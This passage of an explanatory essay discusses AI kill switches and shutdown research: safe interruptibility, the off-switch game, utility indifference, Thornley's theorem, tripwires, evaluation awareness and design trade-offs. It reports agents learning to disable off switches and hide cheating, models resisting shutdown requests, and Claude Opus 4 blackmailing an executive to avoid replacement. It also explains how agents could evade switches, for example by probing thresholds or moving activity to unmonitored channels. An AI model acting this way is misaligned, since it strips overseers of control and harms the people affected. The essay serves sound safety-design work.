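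Their proof for these algorithms assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. It also assumes that the agent carries on after each stop, so it doesn't cover a permanent shutdown. They prove a weaker result for a far more general agent that is too idealised for any computer to run, in which the losses shrink to zero only on average over time. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly without a table of values, can be made safely interruptible.

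An agent that ignores its switch also won't prepare to be stopped. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night and should plan its work so that the stop does little damage. They think getting an agent to plan this way may need a completely different solution. The same problem arises whenever a safe shutdown depends on the system's help, such as when a robot should set down its load before it loses power.

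### Which algorithms learn to anticipate an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to a much wider range of overrides. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. They add one more element,

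P(a | π, s),

the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without an override, this is just the probability that the policy gives to a. A geofence sets it to zero for every action that would cross the line and scales up the others so that they add to 1. Because the formula contains the whole policy, it also covers a monitor that inspects the agent's internal workings, or runs the agent in simulation, before letting it proceed. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that the agent in this model observes the state when it chooses but doesn't observe the override.

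A learning system can adapt to an override in two ways. It can steer towards states where the override is weaker, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. It can also change its current action, or its policy, to avoid triggering the override. Whether it does either depends on what the training algorithm optimises.

Q-learning learns neither to avoid places where it gets stopped nor to disguise what it is doing. Its final estimates are the same as if there were no overrides, because the equations that define them leave overrides out. Evolution strategies learn to do both, because they try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most total reward, which reflects the effect of every override. Standard Sarsa takes account of future overrides but assumes that its present action will go ahead, so it learns to avoid places where it gets stopped but not to disguise its present action.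 Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same repair as Safe-Sarsa, ignores overrides altogether. Earlier researchers had suggested that an algorithm responds to overrides if it learns about the policy it is currently following, but Virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy and still ignores them.

Langlois and Everitt checked these predictions in three small simulated worlds. In the first, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the real task properly gives a reward of 2, and exploiting a flaw in its reward gives 3. The simulated task has the same flaw and gives 0 or 1. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor tests its policy on the simulated one and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, forces the agent to abort with a penalty of 3. In the second world, a supervisor may halt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch.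 In the third, the agent passes a bottle of whisky, and drinking it gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random.

| Algorithm | Behaviour in the supervised task | Reward there | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Cheats openly and is made to abort | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Cheats openly and is made to abort | −3 | No | Yes |
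| Standard Sarsa | Chooses the simulated task and cheats | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Cheats only in the real task | 3 | Yes | No |

The supervised-task results were the same in all 100 training runs. The rewards in the table exclude the 10 percent of cases, picked at random, in which the agent was sent to the task it hadn't chosen. None of the algorithms learned to do the real task honestly. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms that earned the least reward may be the most desirable, because they made the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The off-switch results were less clear, as Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch late in training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to unstable training caused by a fixed learning rate.

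As the last two columns show, an algorithm that doesn't learn to avoid its off switch doesn't learn to avoid damage to itself either, because both change its actions in the same way. Designers can sometimes make it treat the two differently by choosing which action to record for training. When a switch turns "carry" into "stop", the record has to show "stop". If it shows "carry" with no reward, even Q-learning will learn that carrying boxes outside is worth only 0.5, and the robot will stay indoors. For damage, designers could deliberately record the action the agent intended, so that it learns to avoid the whisky without learning to avoid the off switch.

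### The off-switch game

A system that plans can respond to a switch that has never tripped, because it can predict how being stopped would affect its goals. The usual worry is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its switch alone.

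In their model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what U is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch. It can propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the expected value of

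max(U, 0).

Waiting for the human never gives the robot a lower expected payoff than acting at once or switching itself off. If the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because the human will block the action only when it is bad. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

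For humans who make mistakes, suppose that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. Its gain from waiting is then

σ² × (the average rise in the chance of permission per unit of U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is the benefit of stops that depend on how good the action is, and the second is the loss the robot would expect if stops came at random. A robot can therefore have a reason to accept a fallible switch if it is unsure enough and the switch is accurate enough. But too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and this effect grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

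### Replacing the human with an automatic switch

An automatic switch has no view about U. It has a trigger, and the trigger is right only some of the time. Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that a stop is worth 0. The agent's expected value depends on the switch:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acting freely | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
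| Perfect switch | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Switch with 10 percent errors of each kind | 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 | 6.8 |
| Switch that stops half the good actions and misses 10 percent of the bad | 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 | 3.6 |

The agent does better with either of the first two switches than without one. It would rather be without the last, because the actions that this switch stops are worth about +0.7 on average. In general, if f is the share of good actions stopped and m is the share of bad actions missed, the agent benefits from the switch in this example when

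2f + m < 1.

A switch that trips at random never meets this condition, while one that stops every bad action meets it as long as it stops fewer than half of the good ones. False trips waste work, whatever causes them, and enough of them also give even an agent that shares its operators' aims a reason to remove the switch.

The agent's confidence matters as much as the switch's accuracy. If the switch has 10 percent errors of each kind, the agent prefers to be without it when more than about 95 percent sure that the action is good. Suppose the operators correctly estimate that chance at 80 percent, but the agent estimates it at 99 percent. The agent calculates that removing the switch would raise the expected value from 8.89 to 9.7, when removal would actually lower it from 6.8 to 4. The agent would therefore be wrong to disable the switch, even though it was trying to help.

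The calculation also assumes that the agent counts the −20 as a loss. If its designers specified the goal badly, the agent might score +10 whether or not the action does harm. Acting freely would then be worth 10 to the agent, and even a perfect switch would reduce this to 8. The off-switch game is therefore least reassuring about agents with badly specified goals, which are the ones that most need a switch.

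An agent that knows exactly where a boundary trigger is set can predict when it will be stopped, so being stopped there gives it no new information about whether its action was good. It might learn something from its operators' choice of boundary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds this kind of communication to the model by letting the human send the robot messages about their preferences, and finds that the human has no incentive to lie.

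### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach is to design the agent's goal so that being stopped doesn't matter to it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator watching an AI system. The system could take control of the detonator or the person and then misbehave, but it would have no reason to take control if it were indifferent to the explosion.

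*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what a goal of this kind should achieve. The agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and it should not prevent people from pressing the button or cause them to press it. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Within these limits, it should pursue its normal goal.

The obvious method is to give the agent one score for its normal work and another for shutting down when told to. If the agent expects to earn 10 from its work and shutdown pays 2, it has a reason to protect itself from the button. If shutdown pays 20, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Utility indifference adds a correction to the shutdown score, equal to

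(expected score if the button isn't pressed) − (expected shutdown score if it is).

In the first case the correction is 8, so the agent expects 10 either way. The method recalculates the correction for each action the agent considers, and Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't accept even a tiny loss to change the chance of the button being pressed. They also prove that this version of the method has serious faults.

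One problem with Armstrong's method is that the agent won't preserve its own shutdown mechanism. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown button takes slightly more effort, and the method's correction cancels any penalty for not doing so, so the agent leaves it out. A coding agent with such a goal might start helper programs that its kill switch doesn't cover, simply because that was quicker. A later version of the method avoids this problem, but an agent using it acts as if it held false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

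The agent may also "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because the correction gives it whatever it would expect if the button weren't pressed, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button means heads. An agent with an automatic switch could do the same without an arm, by planning to cross the boundary whenever a task went badly.

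Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of calculating the expectation might prevent this, but they consider the neglect of the shutdown mechanism harder to fix. They also point out that the safe state is hard to define. An agent told to dismantle a half-finished building before it shuts down might need to keep running for days.

"Corrigibility" raised doubts about relying on uncertainty to make a system accept shutdown, a year before the off-switch game appeared. A system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants worked better and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Uncertainty helps only if the system treats being switched off as evidence that its goal is wrong.

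*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite of indifference, an AI system that wants to be shut down. If such a system became able to escape human control, it would turn itself off. The main objection is that it might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious. With an automatic switch, though, the system might not need to persuade anyone, because it could trigger the switch itself. If harming people set off the switch, the system would have a reason to harm them.

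### Thornley's theorem and the replies to it

The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a more general result in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains it with an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press less or more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about outcomes, so it has no objection to tampering with the button as such. Under these conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

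Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in however much time it has, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. This differs from indifference, because a small bonus for one option would settle an indifferent agent's choice but doesn't sway an agent that lacks a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for such gaps in an agent's preferences, and requires that its preferences about its task be independent of those about its shutdown.

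In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the remedy on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. They measured how evenly an agent chose among the available run lengths. For two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. According to Thorstad, the trained agents scored close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

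Thorstad objects that an agent can score well on this measure while performing much worse than it could. In his example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five and collect more coins. The trained agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. This is a serious loss if the agent is supposed to decide how long to work. It matters less if the operators set the length of the run, as they might for an agent whose permitted area includes a time limit.

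Thorstad also disputes what Thornley's theorem shows about dangerous agents, because it describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A human request to stop can change what an agent prefers, because the request is evidence that carrying on could end badly and because the agent may care about respecting it. A dog that would like to eat something nasty, for example, may still drop it when told to. Thorstad concludes that deriving a catastrophe from the theorem would require showing that the agent cares very little about human wishes, even when people state them emphatically.

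This reply is less reassuring for an automatic switch, because no person is asking the agent to stop. A trip is evidence of danger only to the extent that the trigger is accurate. In the worked example, when the switch with a 10 percent error rate stops an action, the action is bad 69 percent of the time, so a sensible agent should take a trip seriously. When only 1 percent of alarms are real, as with the monitor in the previous section, a trip by itself is weak evidence that the agent has done anything wrong.

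Training an agent to accept shutdown in familiar situations might not make it accept shutdown in new ones. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training and then faces a new situation. They assumed that all such goals are equally likely. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the value that a goal gives to shutdown with the value it gives to a state the agent could keep returning to turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. If there are many such states, most of the possible goals favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the goals are equally likely, because present AI systems do generalise from their training. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because it is new. Generalisation is imperfect, though, so developers would still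 need to test an agent in unfamiliar situations.

### What applies to present language models

The proofs about Q-learning don't cover current language models. Developers usually train these models for agent tasks with policy-gradient methods, which make the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. These are policy-search methods, which Orseau and Armstrong left as an open question. Langlois and Everitt's analysis gives reason for caution, because methods that maximise total reward can learn to work around an override. But their experiments used tiny simulated worlds and can't show how often this would happen in a large language model.

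Tripping the switch after training doesn't alter a model whose internal parameters are fixed, but the lesson about training records still applies because developers may use logs from deployed agents to train the next version. If they score a stopped run as a failure, they may teach the model to avoid the switch as well as the harm. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving stopped runs out is also likely to introduce a bias. As the coin example suggests, if an agent tripped its switch whenever a task was going badly, the remaining logs would contain mostly successes.

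The off-switch game, utility indifference and Thornley's theorem all describe agents with definite preferences over outcomes. A language model has no utility function that designers can edit, so they cannot apply the indifference correction to it directly. They can still use the off-switch game to work out when a well-meaning agent would have a reason to object to a switch, but they need experiments to find out whether a particular model acts on such reasons. In tests, some language models have interfered with shutdown, although clearer instructions often reduced or ended the interference.

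Models also sometimes keep working when someone merely asks them to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of unfinished software tasks and gave seven current models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across all models, the rate of failure to comply was 0.8 to 3.6 percent, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model on one set was 11.7 percent. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on, saying they had work to finish. This reasoning resembles the coffee argument, but the rates also varied with the wording of the request and the type of task. An agent that fitted Thornley's assumptions would behave much more consistently.

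When models had no way to check whether a stop request was genuine, several of those that most readily obeyed genuine requests were also easy to stop with fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in the data it was reading, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which often ignored genuine requests, stopped for none. A switch that ends the process from outside avoids this trade-off because it doesn't depend on the model's agreement.

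## Whether the system should know about the switch

An agent that knows about its kill switch can change its behaviour before the switch trips. It might stay within its limits, or it might look for a way to disable the switch. Keeping the switch secret makes it harder to disable, but then the switch can't deter the agent from breaking its limits.

### Five senses of "unaware"

Making a system "unaware" of its switch can mean at least five things, some of which are much easier to arrange than others.

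The operator can choose not to tell the system about the switch. A coding agent's instructions, for example, might list the files it may edit without mentioning the monitor that will end its process if it edits others. This takes no extra work, but the underlying model's training data may have included descriptions of such monitors.

If developers never stop a system during training, it has no chance to learn from experience that being stopped reduces its reward, though it could still know about the switch from its instructions. Developers do stop safely interruptible agents during training, but they arrange for the stops not to affect what the agents learn.

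A stricter requirement is that the system can't infer from its surroundings that the switch exists. This is feasible for a warehouse robot if the switch is a relay in the power supply with no data connection to the robot's computer. It is much harder for a software agent, which may be able to list the programs running on its machine, read configuration files or notice that every command takes slightly longer than it should.

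Sometimes the system knows that the switch exists but not where the threshold is. For example, an agent might know that it will be shut down if it deletes too many records, but not how many is too many.

Finally, a system may know everything about the switch and be indifferent to it, like the AI system in Armstrong's detonator example. The operator then has nothing to hide, but such a system is hard to build, and the known methods have serious faults. *Shutdown-seeking AI* proposes a design that even requires the system to know about the switch. The system's goal is to shut down, but it faces barriers that its operators remove once it has finished its work. If it shuts down early, the operators learn that it has become capable enough to get past the barriers.

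An operator can also disclose a rule without disclosing what enforces it. A well-meaning agent needs to know its permitted area so that it doesn't leave by accident, but it doesn't need to know that crossing the boundary will shut it down.

### Tripwires and the case for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy comes from the discussion of tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI systems far more capable than people. He defines a tripwire as a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on a system, "possibly without its knowledge", and shuts the system down if it finds signs of dangerous activity. The developers can then study the recordings and change the system before restarting it, or abandon the project.

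Bostrom describes three things that a tripwire could test. The first is behaviour, such as an attempt to send radio signals from a sealed computer. The second is ability, where the switch trips if the system improves unexpectedly fast or approaches a dangerous level of skill. The third is the content of the system's internal processing, such as a change in how it represents its own goals. Keeping the test secret from the system helps in each case. A system that knew about an ability test could deliberately do badly, and one that knew which behaviour would stop it could avoid that behaviour until nobody was checking.

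His clearest example is a fake network port. Developers build a system that isn't supposed to want internet access, then leave what looks like a connection within its reach and wire it to a shutdown switch. If the system tries to use the port, the developers learn something they couldn't have learned from its good behaviour under open supervision. This works only if the system believes the port is real.

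Secrecy also prevents some side effects of a known switch, because an agent that doesn't know about a trigger can't deliberately avoid it or disable it in advance.

Bostrom contrasts tripwires with "incentive methods", which depend on the system understanding what will happen if it misbehaves. In one of these, the system values a series of secret codes, which its operators hand out as long as it cooperates. An announced kill switch is partly an incentive method, because it can change the system's behaviour without tripping.

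He has doubts about tripwires too. He thinks they are important during development, but that nobody could be confident that a superintelligent system wouldn't find a way around them. Their value also depends on what people do after one is triggered. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, warns that developers may grow impatient when tripwires repeatedly hold up their work. If they restart the system unchanged, or change it just enough to avoid triggering the switch again, they gain no safety. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that tripwires and similar limits mostly gain time, because a less careful developer may build an unrestricted system in the meantime.

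### What a known switch deters

The value of deterrence is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an agent gains 10 if it oversteps its limits and gets away with it, and loses 50 if the switch stops it. If the agent puts the chance of being stopped at p, its expected gain from overstepping is

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 50 = 10 − 60p.

This is negative when p is above 1/6, so the agent holds back if it expects the switch to catch more than about 17 percent of attempts. A known switch that catches half of them would deter the agent, since overstepping would have an expected loss of 20. An agent that has no idea the switch exists sets p at zero and goes ahead.

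Suppose an operator runs 100 agents. Ten will overstep whenever it seems advantageous, and the other 90 never will. Each agent gets one opportunity to overstep. The switch catches half of all attempts and never trips falsely.

| | Known switch | Unknown switch |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to overstep | 0 | 10 |
| Attempts stopped | 0 | 5 |
| Attempts that succeed | 0 | 5 |
| Share of the agents still running that would overstep if it paid | 10 percent | 5.3 percent |

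If the agents know about the switch, it prevents all the harm, but the operator learns nothing about the agents. The log would show no shutdowns whether the agents were well behaved, the switch deterred them or the switch was broken, so the operator would have to trip it deliberately from time to time to check that it works. A switch the agents don't know about identifies five that were willing to overstep. If the agents still running get four more opportunities each and don't learn from the others' disappearance, only about 0.35 percent of those left would be willing. But by then, the ten willing agents would have succeeded about ten times in total.

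False trips make a secret switch less informative, especially when few agents are willing to overstep. If the switch also stops 1 percent of the agents that did nothing wrong, about 85 percent of first-round trips identify a willing agent when one agent in ten is willing, but only about 5 percent do when one in a thousand is.

The information may or may not be worth the harm, depending on where the attempts take place. There is a good case for a secret switch when the system is working on an unused copy of a database, because erasing the copy does almost no harm. But five successful attempts in the first round could ruin the company if the system is working on the live database.

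A known switch can also fail to deter the agent. If it catches only 10 percent of attempts, the agent can expect to gain 4 by overstepping, so it goes ahead. To deter it, the operator would have to catch more attempts or raise the agent's loss from being stopped above 90.

How much the agent loses by being stopped may be hard to control. If being stopped just ends its run, it loses only its unfinished work, which shrinks as the job nears completion. When the remaining work is worth 5 to the agent, it will overstep unless it thinks the chance of being stopped is above two in three, so the switch that easily deterred it at the start no longer does.

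The model also leaves out the option of disabling the switch. If the agent could reliably do this with effort valued at 3, it could remove the switch and overstep for a net gain of 7. Announcing the switch would then be counterproductive. Secrecy helps in this case, but putting the switch beyond the agent's reach would solve the problem more dependably.

Telling a system about the switch does not prevent a malfunction, and an agent that follows instructions planted by an outsider may not weigh the consequences. A language model has no fixed gain of 10 or loss of 50, so a description of the switch might affect it strongly, slightly or not at all, depending on how its developers trained it.

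### How secrets end

Deterrence depends only on what the agent believes, so an imaginary switch would work as well as a real one until somebody tested it. Bostrom considers an extreme version, in which an AI system with modest goals suspects that it lives in a simulation and cooperates in case the simulators reward it. A real switch, likewise, can't deter an agent that doesn't know about it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* mentions the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would destroy the world automatically if anyone attacked the Soviet Union. It fails to deter an attack because the Soviet leadership hasn't announced it yet.

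A secret switch may not stay secret after its first trip. An agent that resumes from its own log can read that its last command never finished and that its credentials stopped working. Other agents on the same project may notice that it has stopped replying. In the worked example, the switch misses an average of one attempt before the first trip reveals it to an agent that remembers being stopped. If the switch catches 10 percent of attempts, the average is nine.

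A language model can also learn the secret from its training data, which may include manuals for safety products, research papers about them and news reports of incidents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can pick up this way. The researchers generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose AI models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. After training on these documents, a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, began to do the same and reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The documents were far more numerous and repetitive than anything likely to be written about one company's kill switch, so ordinary publicity would probably have a weaker effect.

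Cryptographers have a long-standing rule against relying on this kind of secrecy. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer of the nineteenth century, held that a code should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon restated this as "the enemy knows the system". The reason for the rule is that a leaked key is easier to replace than a whole design. Similarly, the operator of a kill switch should assume the agent knows how the switch works and build one that the agent still can't disable. The operator can then keep some details secret as an extra precaution.

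Secrecy makes outside review harder too. The more people who examine a switch, the more likely somebody is to find a gap, such as a second route to the live database that the monitor doesn't cover. An operator can show a secret design to a few auditors who promise not to disclose it, but other users of the same design won't hear about the faults the auditors find. An agent that knows the rules might report a gap itself, though an operator couldn't rely on that.

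Keeping the switch secret also raises a question of honesty towards the system. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, Anthropic says that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios when a real test would be dangerous or infeasible. It acknowledges "important asymmetries of information" and hopes to find ways to help Claude trust it "when it counts". The constitution therefore doesn't rule out a secret tripwire in a test, but the deception would count against using one.

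Under the constitution, Claude may refuse to reveal instructions that a business wants kept confidential but shouldn't claim that it has none. Operators could follow a similar rule, under which they may decline to describe a kill switch but shouldn't tell the agent that there isn't one. Even someone who doubts that present AI systems can be wronged may have a practical reason to follow this rule, because an agent that has learned that its operators lie about shutdown has less reason to believe them when they say, for instance, that a stop is only a pause.

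### Models that recognise tests

A secret switch would reveal little unless language models behave differently when they think someone is watching. There is good evidence that they can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on their internal activity. Given one test prompt and one prompt typical of real use, the probe could pick out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the probe might be picking up differences in style, so the result doesn't establish that the models use this information when they decide what to do.

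In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers placed models in fictional companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. In a variation, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed him in 55.1 percent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it concluded that it was a test.

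The difference is large, but the model sorted the runs itself. Whatever made it conclude that a run was real might also have made it more likely to blackmail the executive. The scenario was also contrived to leave the model few alternatives. In a later post on the same research, Anthropic writes that it has since changed its safety training significantly, so the rates shouldn't be applied to its current models.

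Experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested are better evidence of cause, but their results are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues review several, including two from 2025. In one, adding passages about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. The other altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, and the effects differed between models in size and direction. But in 2026 Knecht and colleagues added or removed such passages in the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. It seems that believing it is being tested can change how a model behaves, but we can't assume that it will, or that the change will be for the better.

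An operator who keeps a switch secret may not be able to tell from the agent's reasoning whether it has guessed that the switch exists. Donnelly and colleagues quote figures from the UK AI Security Institute comparing two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of test situations, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11 percent. A model can therefore mention tests less often while becoming better at recognising them.

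Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect from internal activity when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained their altered Qwen model to stop writing about tests in its reasoning but to keep adding the section sign to its answers, so the sign still showed when the model had recognised a test. They then tried ten linear probes and two other families of methods, all developed without using the sign's meaning. None could reliably predict whether the sign would appear. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues.

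The sign appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 0.2 percent of runs on a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenarios. When the researchers told the model outright that it was being tested, the rate rose from 5 to 94.3 percent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but only to 0.4 percent on the blackmail scenarios. The sign probably doesn't work well as a measure in long tasks with tools, which are the tasks that matter most for a kill switch, so the low rate doesn't show that models fail to recognise tests that look like office work.

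All these studies concern a model's belief that it is in a test. Knowing that a switch will end its run might affect a model differently. A model that thinks it is in a test may behave well to get a good score or because it has learned what testers look for, or it may behave badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing or observing it, and to behave as if the consequences may be real. If a model did this reliably, whether it knew about the switch would matter much less.

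### Speed cameras and trading halts

People have lived with automatic enforcement, such as speed cameras, for decades. In Britain, the cameras are generally meant to be seen. Cheng Keat Tang of the London School of Economics estimated in *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (2017) that they reduced accidents by 17 to 39 percent and deaths by 58 to 68 percent within 500 metres. Beyond about 1.5 kilometres, he found signs that accidents rose, which suggests that some drivers speed up again after passing the camera.

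From 1997, the police in one region of New Zealand hid their speed cameras on roads with a limit of 100 kilometres an hour, while the other regions kept theirs visible. Keall, Povey and Frith evaluated the first two years in *Further results from a trial comparing a hidden speed camera programme with visible camera operation* (2002). The hidden cameras were associated with about 11 percent fewer crashes and 19 percent fewer casualties on such roads than the visible ones.

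The trial supports announcing a switch while concealing some of the details, but it doesn't show that a secret switch would work. The trial was publicized, and signs still marked the stretches of road where the police could use cameras. Drivers therefore knew that cameras existed and roughly where they might be, but not whether one was present on a given day. Besides the cameras' visibility, the trial also changed the publicity and the number of speeding tickets, which may have had effects of their own.

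Trading halts in stock markets illustrate the risk of announcing too much about a switch. Many exchanges stop trading automatically when prices move by a set percentage. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which pushes prices towards the limit and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016. A move of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent ended it for the day. On 7 January, the index fell 5 percent within about 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent in a minute or two. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days, two of which had ended early. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the announced limits don't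 fully explain the selling.

More systematic studies differ on how common the effect is. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share's price could move no more than 7 percent in a day. It found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction, after which trading continued. Traders may have less reason to hurry when a halt is brief and they can still trade during it.

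These parallels hold only in part. A driver remembers being fined, but an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one can be deterred only by what is in its instructions or training. Drivers also dislike fines for similar reasons, whereas nobody can be sure what would deter a given model. The rebound beyond the camera is a closer parallel. An agent that knows a monitor reads its database commands but not its emails could shift an unwanted activity to email without trying to disable anything.

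The magnet effect depends on traders competing to get out first, which a single agent has no reason to do. But several agents that share one limit might behave like traders. If ten agents know that the switch will stop them all when their combined requests reach 1,000 a minute, each has a reason to get its requests in early. A single agent could also rush and skip checks if it expected to be stopped before it finished. A stop that saves the agent's work and lets it resume would weaken both reasons to hurry.

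### Announcing the switch and hiding the threshold

The middle course is to tell the system that the switch exists, what its permitted area is and what happens if it leaves, while keeping some thresholds secret or changing them at random. This keeps most of the deterrence and lets the operator withhold details without lying about them. It also follows Kerckhoffs's principle if the operator treats the threshold like a key, a small secret that can be replaced when it leaks.

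A threshold that never changes is a poor key, though, because an agent could find it by trial and error. Suppose the agent knows that the switch trips at some number of deleted records between 50 and 150. If the operator restarted it after each trip and it remembered the results, it could find the number in about seven attempts by always trying the middle of the remaining range. A modern encryption key has too many possible values to find by trial and error. The operator can prevent the search by drawing a new threshold every hour, because the agent then can't use earlier results to find the current one.

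Random thresholds also prevent an agent from working safely just below a fixed limit. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150 deletions an hour, the agent's chance of being shut down rises by one percentage point with each deletion after the fiftieth. The agent in the worked example, which holds back when that chance exceeds 1/6, would stop deleting at about 66.

But the random threshold would cause more false trips. A legitimate job that deletes 80 records in an hour would never trip a switch fixed at 100, but the random one would stop it 30 percent of the time. The switch would also be harder to test, because the same job might finish one day and be stopped the next. Recording each threshold where the agent can't read it would at least let staff reconstruct what happened.

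Inspections can be random as well. In the worked example, a monitor that catches half the harmful actions it reads could read 40 percent of all actions and still stop 20 percent of attempts, enough to deter an agent that knows this figure. This would save a lot of computing time, but it works only on agents that weigh the risk. A malfunctioning agent would get 80 percent of its harmful actions through, compared with 50 percent if the monitor read everything. Random inspection is therefore a poor guard against a single command that could erase a live database.

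How much to tell the system about the switch depends on the trigger. Hiding a fixed boundary, such as a list of permitted files, gains little, because a well-meaning agent needs the list and the switch should block every crossing anyway. Hiding the threshold makes more sense for a measured quantity or a suspicion score, because an agent that knew the limit could stay just below it. Fully secret switches are best kept for tests in which breaking the rule does no damage, such as Bostrom's fake network port. Even then, a model that has read about fake ports may recognise the trap and avoid it, so an untriggered switch is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

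## Stopping machines at the edge of their permitted area

If a switch can enforce a fixed boundary every time, the boundary needs neither secrecy nor deterrence. The best evidence on whether a switch can do this comes from aircraft, drones and road vehicles. Engineers have developed a method for these machines called runtime assurance, in which a simple, thoroughly verified monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it when the machine nears a safety limit.

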